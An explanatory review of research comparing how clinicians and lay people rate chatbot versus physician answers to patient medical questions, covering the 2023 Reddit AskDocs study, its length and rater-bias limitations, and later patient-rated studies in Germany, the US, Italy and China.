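# Lay trust in chatbot medical answers compared with physician answers

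## What is being compared, and why is a medical answer hard to judge?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are conversational products that run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Many people now ask chatbots medical questions, and since 2023 researchers have been comparing the replies with those of physicians. They usually take a real patient's question, collect one reply from a doctor and one from a chatbot, and ask people to score both. The chatbot's replies have usually scored higher on quality and empathy.

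How much a chatbot's higher score means depends on who rated the answers and what they could know. The best-known study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used ratings from licensed health professionals, so its result does not show what patients prefer or believe. Later studies brought in lay raters, meaning people without medical training.

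### One question, two replies

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reprints one such pair of replies in full. The question comes from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer strangers' questions. A frightened 28-year-old wrote that a cardiologist was checking for an aortic coarctation, a narrowing of the main artery out of the heart. The patient had high blood pressure, pale legs and cold feet, and had read that people who go without treatment in infancy live to 35 on average. The patient asked whether the diagnosis seemed unlikely and whether there was reason for optimism if it was confirmed.

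The doctor who replied would not guess at the diagnosis without an examination and an ultrasound scan of the heart. The doctor did explain that the figure of 35 years, which had frightened the patient, applies to people who never get treated, and said this patient's chances were good: "you will not drop dead suddenly". ChatGPT's reply, from December 2022, opened with sympathy, explained what a coarctation is, pointed out that other conditions cause the same symptoms and described the surgery. It ended with advice to trust the cardiologist and perhaps see a mental health professional about the anxiety. It did not mention the figure of 35 years.

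A lay reader can form a view on which reply is kinder, clearer, or closer to what the patient asked. But the doctor's promise about sudden death comes a few lines after the same doctor listed aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the aorta, among the ways this disease kills, and a reader without medical training has no way to work out how the two statements fit together.

### How many people ask

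The newest national US figures come from a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In the same survey, 51% of adults used chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026), so about two in three chatbot users use them for health.

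Other polls give somewhat different numbers because they ask the question differently. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked in February and March about use in the past year and got 32%. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also gives this figure. When KFF (2026) asked in May about use at least once a month, the share was 29%, up from 17% two years before. West Health (2026) found a share of one in four in a survey from the last months of 2025.

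In KFF's winter poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional within the past year, and 58% of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health later followed up with a clinician. But Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them, so no clinician checked the answer before they made that decision.

### Perceived quality, trust, willingness to follow, accuracy

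The claims that people rated the chatbot higher, that they trust it, and that it gives better advice are easy to confuse, but a study needs a different measurement for each.

Perceived quality is how good a rater says an answer is, whether or not it is correct. Ruben and colleagues asked participants to score "the quality of information provided" after reading a single reply. Such a score combines many aspects of an answer. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* separates quality into ten domains, including empathy, references and recognition of uncertainty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering questions from Reddit, received more than 90% broad agreement from the assessors in every domain except references.

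Trust is an attitude towards the source or the answer. Following older research on automation, Zhou and colleagues distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour. Someone can trust a chatbot in general and still not accept its answer about a dose. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In KFF's winter poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In Gallup's poll, whose question allowed a neutral answer, the figure was 33% among recent users.

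Willingness to follow advice is closer to behaviour than perceived quality or trust, although most experiments measure it only by what participants say. A survey of 297 paid online participants by Yun and Bickmore (2025) suggests that it can differ from the other two measures. Perceived quality and trust varied little between chatbots, search engines and health websites, but people acted on chatbot advice less often than on advice from the older sources. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 had followed the advice and only 12 had cross-checked it, which was also less than for other sources. This is only weak evidence, because the group was small and may have asked chatbots different sorts of question.

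Accuracy is whether the medical content is correct. It must be assessed independently of lay ratings, because averaging those ratings cannot show whether an answer is correct. Without that assessment, researchers cannot identify overtrust (more trust than an answer's accuracy warrants) or test discrimination, the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones. In one experiment, physicians first marked answers for accuracy, which allowed researchers to find that lay people trusted the AI answers marked inaccurate about as much as they trusted doctors' answers.

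### The tools of the comparison

Most of the studies use a rating scale from 1 to 5. Ayers and colleagues had clinicians rate quality using five phrases, from "very poor" to "very good", then converted the ratings to numbers. Ruben and colleagues used a scale from "not at all" to "very". A 4 on one scale is not equivalent to a 4 on the other, and averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

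In a blinded rating, the rater does not know whether a person or a machine wrote the answer. Ayers and colleagues removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", shuffled the order and labelled the replies response 1 and response 2. Blinding hides the source but not the style, so a rater who has read a lot of chatbot prose may still guess. Other researchers attach a label saying who wrote the answer, sometimes falsely, to see how the label alone affects the score.

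The comparator is the set of human answers that the chatbot's answers are judged against. Ayers and colleagues used replies that unpaid volunteers wrote to strangers they could not examine, and Ruben and colleagues reused that material. Those replies averaged 52 words, so the coarctation reply, at roughly 300, was unusually long. Doing better than the typical forum reply does not show that a chatbot would do better than a doctor who has the patient's records and twenty minutes.

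A reference standard is whatever a study treats as the truth, either a later diagnosis or a physician panel's agreement on the right disposition (the recommended next step for the patient, from self-care to calling an ambulance). Ayers and colleagues had no reference standard, so three clinicians scored each exchange and the researchers averaged the scores. They describe this method as suited to matters with no ground truth, such as judging figure skating. The scores therefore measure perceived quality, though as judged by clinicians, who have far more medical knowledge than lay readers.

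Last comes the effect size. A gap of half a point on one scale is hard to set beside a gap of half a point on another, so researchers divide the gap between two averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The result is the standardized mean difference, or *d*:

*d* = (average for the chatbot − average for the doctors) ÷ standard deviation

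Suppose chatbot replies average 3.6 and doctors' replies 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Then *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the chatbot's scores lie above the doctors' average, compared with 50% if the two averages were equal. Ruben and colleagues follow the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

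The choice of divisor can change an effect size from medium to large. Ruben and colleagues found that the chatbot averaged 3.25 on empathy (SD 0.80) and the physicians 2.60 (SD 0.76). Dividing the gap of 0.65 by the typical spread, 0.78, gives a *d* of 0.83, which is large. They report 0.56, which is medium, because they treated the two replies to each question as a pair and divided by the spread of the differences within pairs, about 1.15. Both calculations are legitimate, so a *d* of 0.56 in one paper and 0.83 in another may describe the same gap.

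### Why the outcome does not settle it

Medical advice is much harder to judge by its results than a plumber's work, where people can see whether the leak stopped and decide whether to call again. This was true long before chatbots.

One reason medical answers are hard to judge is that many complaints clear up by themselves. Another AskDocs user in the sample of Ayers and colleagues had been coughing for three or four weeks and worried about lung damage. The doctor suggested a decongestant, mentioned possible mild asthma, and added that realistically it "just takes time". Suppose that 90 in 100 such coughs clear up within a month whatever anyone does, and that good advice raises this to 95. Worthless advice would then seem right nine times out of ten. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence (an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level), a trial would need about 430 people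 in each group, so a patient can't tell from one cough whether the advice helped.

Satisfaction figures call for caution. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful. Good advice would produce a number like that, but so might ineffective advice on complaints that were going away anyway, especially if it was clearly written.

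Harm from a wrong medical answer can appear late and be hard to trace to its source. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that a person whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a delayed diagnosis with the conversation. In their opening case, the connection was discovered. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, once he was lucid enough to explain the swap, and they could not retrieve the conversation.

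The patient also never sees what would have happened under the other advice. The 28-year-old with the suspected coarctation can follow only one reply, and a good outcome is not evidence that the other reply was wrong.

Economists call medical treatment a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an older classification of search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge only through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. The stock example of a credence good is car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006),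 attributes the difficulty to customers not knowing what they need. Afterwards they can see whether the problem is still there, but if it has gone, they cannot tell whether they got the right treatment or more than they needed. The survey also mentions a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

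The idea of credence goods fits the people who consult chatbots better than it fits the chatbots. In the standard model, the expert knows the right treatment and may profit by selling another. Economists have begun to apply this model to AI experts. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty (2025)* predicts that customers who can see that an AI expert aims at the greatest total benefit will stop expecting too little treatment. With a chatbot's medical answer, however, the worry is mostly that it is simply wrong. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately left out differences in experts' ability to diagnose, which they considered less specific to credence goods. The usual protections don't cover chatbot errors either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list the physician's oath and its legal counterpart among the institutions that guard against undertreatment, but DeVerna and colleagues observe that consumer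 chatbots are not subject to licensing or malpractice liability at all.

Even so, 56% of adults in KFF's May poll were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Among those who used AI for health at least monthly, the share was 69%. The gap may not mean that practice improves judgment, because using a credence good mostly doesn't teach people to judge its quality. It is at least as likely that confident people use chatbots more.

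Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with a medical education may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is really necessary. Ayers and colleagues chose raters with medical training, although these clinicians had only the text of the question to go on.

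## Why did clinicians prefer the chatbot in the 2023 Reddit study?

Ayers and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot's answers were good enough to help doctors handle patients' electronic messages. After the pandemic started, patients sent 1.6 times as many messages as before, and each one added 2.3 minutes of work in the health record. Some clinics tried billing for replies, and patients then wrote less. Others passed messages to staff with less training.

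The researchers could not paste real clinic messages into ChatGPT because it did not then comply with US health privacy law, and removing personal details might have changed the questions. Instead, they used public questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum, which had about 474,000 members and moderators who checked the credentials of health professionals who answered there. They drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with a question from a different member and the first reply from a verified physician. On 22 and 23 December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted the full text of each question into a new session so that earlier questions could not affect the answer. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

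Four physicians and a nurse practitioner rated the replies, and all five were among the paper's eleven authors. Their fields included paediatrics, internal medicine and oncology. Three of the five evaluated each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. Each rater read the whole question and both replies, then chose the better reply, with no option to call a tie. The rater then scored each reply for "the quality of information provided" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The empathy scale had five steps, from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic".

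### A wide gap on every score

ChatGPT did better than the physicians on every measure. In the table below, a reply counts as good when its three quality scores average 4 or more, and as less than acceptable when they average under 3.

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred (share of 585 evaluations) | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Average quality, 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Average empathy, 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
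| Replies of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

Calculated from the published figures, these gaps have a *d* of about 1.3 for quality and 1.9 for empathy, where 0.8 already counts as large. They are this large partly because Ayers and colleagues averaged three raters' scores for each reply before comparing. Averages vary less than single scores, which makes the standard deviation smaller and *d* larger. The often repeated figure that ChatGPT was empathetic 9.8 times as often as the doctors is also based on a small number, since only nine of the doctors' 195 replies (4.6%) were rated empathetic.

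The researchers gave an uncertainty range of 75.0% to 81.8% for the 78.6% preference for the chatbot. That is about the range that 585 independent verdicts would give, but three raters judged each pair of answers, so the verdicts were not independent. If the three raters had always agreed, the study would have had only 195 separate verdicts, and the range would be roughly 73% to 84%. Both ranges are well above 50%, so chance does not explain the preference.

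Two of the six exchanges printed in the paper show that the raters' preferences did not always follow their scores. In one, someone had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The doctor listed eight danger signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The raters gave this reply 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's 4.33, but all three preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high for empathy. In the other, a patient had been coughing for weeks. ChatGPT's reply scored slightly higher for both quality and empathy, but two of the three raters preferred the doctor's.

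Quality and empathy scores were also correlated, at 0.59 for the doctors' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Raters may have marked curt replies down on both scales, whatever their medical content. Alternatively, some doctors may have taken more trouble and written replies that were both kinder and more informative.

### The length of the answers

ChatGPT's replies were four times as long as the doctors'. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at the University of Edinburgh, said that without a control for length nobody could know whether the raters had judged style or content. The Science Media Centre, a British press office, published her comment in *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* when the study came out.

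Ayers and colleagues checked whether the length of the replies affected the result. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when they kept only the doctors' replies that were longer than the median, and to 62.0% when they kept only the longest quarter.

Raters' preference for ChatGPT weakened mainly against the doctors' longest replies. The published percentages obscure this because the longer half of the replies includes the longest quarter. If each quarter received the same number of ratings, those percentages imply that raters preferred ChatGPT about 86% of the time against the shorter half, 81% against the next quarter and 62% against the longest quarter.

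Even the longest quarter of the doctors' replies was shorter on average than ChatGPT's replies, which averaged 211 words. Three-quarters of the doctors' replies ran to 62 words or fewer, so a reply of 63 words could count among the longest quarter. The published average for all the doctors' replies was 52 words, so the averages of the four quarters must add up to 208. The second and third quarters must each average at least 17 words, because only the shortest quarter falls below 17. That leaves an average of at most about 175 words for the longest quarter.

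The study did not compare replies of equal length, so the 62% figure does not estimate what raters would choose in such a comparison. The figure is also imprecise. Its published range is 54.0% to 69.3%, but it comes from only about 49 exchanges. If the three raters had always agreed, the range would be about 48% to 76%, which includes an even split. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, concluded on the Science Media Centre page that ChatGPT might not win a comparison at equal length.

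None of this proves that raters preferred answers because they were longer. Doctors who wrote more may have been more careful, or may have picked questions they knew a lot about. A longer answer can also be a better one. When someone with bleach in the eye asked about going blind, the doctor wrote that it sounded fine, that one should always flush the eye, and that Poison Control was available by phone. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes and which symptoms needed urgent care, but did not mention Poison Control. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, and its more detailed medical advice could easily explain why.

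A better test is to hold the chatbot to the doctors' length. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) took 200 cancer questions from AskDocs and told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average for the doctors' replies. Six cancer and palliative care physicians rated the replies, with three rating each one. GPT-3.5, the model behind the 2023 result, stayed close to the limit, averaging 136 words. Its lead in quality was 0.25 points (3.25 against 3.00), compared with 0.87 in the earlier study. On medical accuracy, scored separately, it got 3.31 against the doctors' 3.16, a difference that could be due to chance. Its lead in empathy was 0.74 points, about half the 1.50 that Ayers and colleagues found.

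The two studies had different raters and questions, and Chen and colleagues used a different empathy scale, so the drop may not all be due to length. Still, the doctors' quality scores were roughly the same in both studies, while GPT-3.5's fell from 4.13 to 3.25. Length was clearly not the only factor, since GPT-4, a stronger model, averaged 140 words and still scored higher than the doctors on accuracy, quality and empathy. The third chatbot, Claude, did best overall but exceeded the limit by about 70 words. The limit also matched only the average length of the doctors' replies, so a 136-word chatbot reply could still be compared with a much shorter one from a doctor.

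Chatbots seem to lose some of their lead in empathy in other settings too when their replies are shorter. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of empathy. In one, medical students found ChatGPT's replies more empathetic than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues when the researchers pooled its full and brief replies, but the brief replies alone had no statistically significant lead.

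### Volunteers answering strangers

Many of the volunteers' replies read like quick triage. One person worried that a hard lump in the penis was cancer. The doctor wrote that it was not an emergency, that an emergency department would not do much before Monday, and that the patient should book the first available appointment. This was useful advice about where to go, but it got 3.33 for quality and 1.67 for empathy. ChatGPT discussed possible causes, wrote that most such lumps are benign, and got a perfect 5 for quality.

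In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a 2023 letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi argued that the doctors were writing the way people write on Reddit, while ChatGPT used its standard chat tone. They suggested that the results might have been more comparable if the researchers had told ChatGPT to answer like a Reddit user. Davenport similarly pointed out that the doctors knew anyone could read their replies, whereas ChatGPT was designed for conversation with one person.

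Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023) wrote a second letter on the question in the same journal, also titled *Machine-Made Empathy?*, and Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023) replied for the original team under that title.

The comparison fairly supports the claim that ChatGPT wrote better replies than volunteers on a forum, since both had only the text of the question. It is weaker evidence about a patient's own doctor, who may draw on an established relationship and the patient's history. Ayers and colleagues named the forum as their study's main limitation for this reason, but they did not measure how much doctors use that relationship and history in ordinary replies. According to the university's press release, members of the team thought the forum exchanges resembled their clinical experience, but this was only their impression.

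Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at Bath, accepted on the Science Media Centre page that the chatbot and the doctors were compared under equal conditions, but said that text-only exchange is natural for a chatbot and not for a doctor. His father, a doctor, sometimes took calls in the middle of the night from people who had become afraid of dying and needed to hear a doctor's voice, which a written reply to a stranger can't provide.

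In 2025, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* examined 50 new AskDocs questions, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. Four medical practitioners scored the replies and gave the doctors' replies negative ratings at least 45% of the time in nine of ten domains. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better in every domain except references. But the paper states that the forum replies were included as examples of what people can find online, not as a benchmark of how physicians perform. The 2023 results need the same caution, because the 27% of doctors' replies rated below "acceptable" may reflect the forum more than doctors in general.

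### Co-authors as raters

Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that having co-authors rate the replies could have biased the scores, even though the raters did not know the sources or any early results. JournalFeed's review for clinicians, *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, said that this choice "introduces clear bias". Aaron Goodman, an oncologist and one of the five raters, later called ChatGPT "a prescription I'd like to give to my inbox". He was quoted in *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, a press release from Ayers's institute, the Qualcomm Institute at the University of California San Diego. Goodman said this after seeing the results, so it does not show that he favoured ChatGPT while he was scoring.

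Blinding would protect against such bias only if the raters could not recognise the chatbot by the length and style of its replies. Davenport thought that these "surely made it obvious in practice". *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a later study of advice on medicines, supports him. The chatbot's replies had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians', and three evaluators with different levels of expertise identified the chatbot's replies in 69, 70 and 70 of 70 cases. Those evaluators may have had more practice at recognising chatbot prose than anyone had in the winter of 2022 to 2023. Even if the Reddit study's raters did recognise the chatbot, we would not know which way this biased them, because a rater who spots a machine may judge its replies more harshly or more kindly.

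Ayers and colleagues used new scales that they had neither piloted nor validated, so no earlier work had shown that the scores measure what they are supposed to. Howcroft and colleagues found the same weakness in 14 of their 15 studies. Clinicians can also disagree a lot about such scores. When the OMNI team had clinicians rate AI outputs and forum replies in four tasks, any two of them chose the same category only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task. Ayers and colleagues averaged three raters' scores, which reduces the effect of this disagreement but cannot remove a preference the raters share, such as one for thorough answers.

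Ayers and colleagues did not ask the raters to score accuracy separately or check each reply for errors or invented facts, though raters could consider accuracy when judging quality. In one printed exchange, someone reported blood after using the toilet, painful swelling and a bad smell. The doctor replied only that it could be an infected pilonidal cyst (an infected pocket in the skin near the tailbone) and that the person should see a primary care provider or go to urgent care. ChatGPT's much longer reply also recommended seeing someone soon, and listed haemorrhoids, fissures, infection, abscesses, cancer and bowel disease, but not a pilonidal cyst. It scored 4.00 for quality, compared with 3.00 for the doctor's reply. Nobody examined the patient, so it is unknown whether the doctor's guess was right. If it was, the reply that left out the correct diagnosis got the higher score. Davenport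 found a similar problem in an exchange about a swallowed toothpick, where he thought the doctor's answer was more accurate.

No patients rated the replies. Ayers and colleagues noted that patients may judge empathy differently from clinicians and may react badly to a reply written by a machine. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, added that views of empathy may also differ between groups of patients. In a later study by Ruben and colleagues, lay raters also scored the chatbot higher on the same material.

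### Drafts for doctors, and the headlines

Ayers and colleagues suggested that chatbots might help by drafting replies for doctors or their staff to edit. They called for randomized trials to test whether this improves the replies, reduces burnout and helps patients, and cautioned against drawing definite conclusions about clinical use before there was more research.

Publicity for the study simplified its findings. The raters had scored only perceived quality, but the institute's press release had "outperforms physicians" in its title, and Ayers told the news site MedPage Today that ChatGPT "wins in a landslide". Four days after publication, Fox News ran *ChatGPT found to give better medical advice than real doctors* (2023). Newser's *In ChatGPT vs. Actual Doctors, an 'Unexpected' Result* (2023) stated under its headline that patients had rated the chatbot more empathetic, although the raters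 were health professionals, as the article itself explained.

McPhillips's CNN article, *ChatGPT may have better bedside manner than some doctors*, was more careful than some other coverage. It included Lapata's warning about length and a comment from David Asch, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that ChatGPT's measured tone instils a confidence that may not be warranted. But the article misreported the size of the difference. The paper found that doctors scored 21% lower for quality and 41% lower for empathy, and CNN reported that ChatGPT scored 21% and 41% higher. ChatGPT actually scored 27% and 70% higher, though percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

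Specialists also overinterpreted the scores. On the Science Media Centre page, Cristianini and Aitken both said the raters had assessed accuracy. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*, published for general readers the following year, listed accuracy among the things the study had not set out to test, along with whether patients would accept a bot's answer to a question meant for their doctor.

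Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who co-wrote an invited commentary published the same day as the study, told Stanford Medicine that he warned trainees against using such models as a medical reference. He said a doctor who is unsure will usually say so, whereas ChatGPT made things up and sounded confident. He also thought researchers should evaluate how using these systems affects patients and clinicians, rather than evaluating the systems alone.

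That criticism also applies to the drafting proposal. Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's unedited replies with replies the doctors wrote without its help. They acknowledged that they had not evaluated how an assistant would change clinicians' replies. UC San Diego Health was nevertheless already starting to introduce AI drafts for clinicians to review, according to its chief medical officer, Christopher Longhurst, a co-author of the study.

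The safety of chatbot-drafted answers depends on how well doctors check them. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, thought drafting was a reasonable early use, but warned on the Science Media Centre page that people rely too much on machines that are usually right. He suggested occasionally inserting deliberately wrong drafts to see whether doctors caught them.

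## Do patients and other lay raters prefer the chatbot too?

They mostly do, at least when they read answers to other people's questions. Ruben and colleagues found that lay raters scored the chatbot's Reddit replies higher than the doctors', and patients in Germany and the United States have also given chatbots higher scores. But the chatbot's advantage was smaller or absent in several studies where the doctors wrote more carefully or knew the patient. In one of these, people with cancer trusted the doctors far more on questions about treatment.

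### Patients at a German hospital

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where patients write to medical specialists, choosing 20 at random from each of five fields, including paediatrics and trauma surgery. In August 2023 they put each question to ChatGPT (GPT-4) and asked it to write as if it were a physician. They then deleted phrases that gave away the author. Patients at a hospital in Ludwigshafen and at partner practices rated each reply from one to five stars for how empathetic or friendly it was and for whether it would have helped them.

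The patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 for empathy and 4.04 for usefulness, compared with 2.70 and 2.98 for the website's doctors. Fifteen specialists, three from each field, rated the same replies and saw almost the same gap in empathy, 4.49 to 3.07. They also rated correctness, which the patients were not asked to rate, and ChatGPT again scored higher, 4.51 to 3.55.

The study's 2,000 patient ratings of each source come from only 64 people, who rated about 30 questions each on average. The researchers recruited whoever was available and did not record education. The patients were also rating answers to other people's questions, and "Would the response to this question have helped you?" is hard to answer for someone who never had the problem.

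Sixteen of ChatGPT's 100 replies contained advice that at least one of the three specialists in the field marked as potentially harmful. The specialists scored these replies lower for usefulness and correctness, but the patients rated them as highly as the rest. Spotting the problem could take expertise, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer. However, two specialists agreed on a flag in only one of the 16 cases, so in the other 15 most of the specialists had not objected either. The specialists saw potential harm more often in the replies from the website's doctors, in 16.6% of cases compared with about 5% for ChatGPT.

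### Messages to real clinics

The doctors on the German website were writing to strangers, whereas *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 59 messages that patients had sent to their own clinicians at Stanford through the electronic health record, along with the clinicians' replies. Six clinicians rated these replies and several sets of AI replies for information quality and empathy. The best-rated AI set came from Stanford's own GPT system with specially written instructions. Thirty lay people from a Stanford research registry then rated that set and the clinicians' replies for satisfaction from 1 to 5, with three people rating each reply.

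The AI replies averaged 3.96 and the clinicians' 3.05. The AI replies scored higher in all three fields, with 4.09 to 3.25 in cardiology, 3.82 to 2.94 in internal medicine and 4.00 to 2.90 in endocrinology.

Kim and colleagues concluded that lay satisfaction does not necessarily follow clinicians' judgement. Lay raters were most satisfied with the AI's replies on cardiology, while clinicians rated its replies on endocrinology highest for quality and empathy. This is thin evidence, because the lay scores for the two fields differ by 0.09 points with a standard error of about 0.24, so the order could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two groups' ratings reply by reply would better show whether lay raters liked the same answers as the clinicians.

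The comparison also slightly favored the AI. Kim and colleagues had picked the best of several AI versions but used the replies that clinicians had sent during ordinary work. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, roughly 45 words, against 1,471 characters for the AI. A patient who saw the doctor last week may find two lines clear and even friendly, but a stranger reading them in a survey lacks that background. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the patients who wrote the messages might have been satisfied by different things than the survey readers were.

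*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest American survey of this kind. Nearly all of its 1,455 raters were past or current patients of Duke University's health system who had volunteered to advise it. They read invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote one set of replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote another that physicians checked and barely changed. Averaged across what raters were told about who wrote the replies, the chatbot's scored 0.30 points higher on satisfaction, 0.28 on usefulness and 0.43 on feeling cared for, all on five-point scales. Most satisfaction ratings were positive for both sets, at 85.0% for the chatbot's replies and 75.6% for the physicians'.

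Cavalier and colleagues had plenty of raters but few replies. Their 18 versions combined three messages, two authors (GPT-3.5 or a physician) and three kinds of author label, so each message had only one chatbot reply and one physician reply. With 1,455 raters, they could measure very precisely how people felt about those six texts, but could say much less about whether physicians and GPT-3.5 would compare the same way on other messages.

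Two more studies had similar results. In *Assessing the Role of the Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) in Alzheimer's Disease*, four neurologists, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 14 questions, the models in both English and Chinese. Patients' relatives and other neurologists were both more satisfied with the models' answers overall. The GPT answers averaged 669 characters and the neurologists' 578, a much smaller gap than at Stanford, although the neurologists' answers varied enormously in length. In the Australian survey *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 195 of 275 participants (70.9%) preferred to receive a summary written by AI rather than by a person. Participants were more evenly split on which one the AI had written. According to their comments, they judged empathy mostly by wording and style. The survey used only one pair of summaries, so the caution about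 Duke's six texts applies even more here.

### Where the doctors held their own

Maida, Moccia and colleagues (2024) gave the physicians a better chance in *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*. They recruited 34 Italian neurologists who treat multiple sclerosis and regularly answer patients' messages. One group listed common questions from patients' emails, and a second group chose four of them. Five neurologists then wrote the answers together in online meetings, and five others checked ChatGPT's answers (from GPT-3.5) and found no errors. In September 2023, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis read both answers to each question without knowing which was ChatGPT's.

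| Question | Preferred ChatGPT | Satisfaction with ChatGPT | Satisfaction with neurologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do about feeling more tired in summer | 69% | 3.63 | 3.02 |
| What to do about a new lesion on a brain scan | 59% | 3.62 | 3.30 |
| Whether tiring sooner on long walks means a relapse | 39% | 3.22 | 3.63 |
| Whether a prescribed antibiotic is safe to take | 38% | 3.17 | 3.57 |

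Across the four questions, raters chose ChatGPT's answers 51% of the time, practically a tie. Average satisfaction was also about equal, but ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on empathy, on a scale from 10 to 50. People with a university education were 13% less likely to choose its answers than people who had finished only secondary school.

The results don't clearly show that patients preferred ChatGPT for general advice and neurologists for clinical judgement. The relapse and antibiotic questions fit that pattern because they ask for a judgement on a particular case, but the question about a new lesion on a scan, which is also about a particular case, does not. With only four questions, any pattern may reflect how well the neurologists happened to write each answer.

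A Chinese study of messages between cancer patients and their doctors provides more evidence for such a split. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 consultations from 17 oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same patients. They classed 2,364 consultations as patient education, in which the patient wanted something explained, such as a symptom or a test result. In the other 1,893, the patient wanted help with a treatment decision. Three oncologists rated the replies for accuracy, completeness and safety. Twenty people in treatment for cancer, who had themselves exchanged such messages with oncologists, rated completeness and trustworthiness. Both panels also rated empathy. The researchers mixed the order of the replies and did not reveal their source.

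The patients rated 77.5% of the doctors' replies on patient education as at least moderately trustworthy, and 77.6% of the chatbot's. For replies on treatment decisions, the share was 93.3% for the doctors and 50.7% for the chatbot. The patients also found the chatbot's replies on treatment less complete.

The two panels disagreed most about empathy. The table shows the share of replies each panel rated "great" or "excellent", the top two of five grades.

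| Kind of question | Raters | Doctors' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Patient education | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Treatment decisions | Patients | 70% | 17% |

With only the oncologists' ratings, this would have been another study that favored the chatbot on empathy. Bai and colleagues suggest that doctors saw the chatbot's long replies as caring, while patients struggled to find the main point in them. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

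The oncologists rated 96.9% of the chatbot's replies on treatment as fully accurate, compared with 98.0% of the doctors', but the chatbot's trust score on treatment decisions was 43 points lower. If the oncologists were right, the patients distrusted many replies that contained no medical error.

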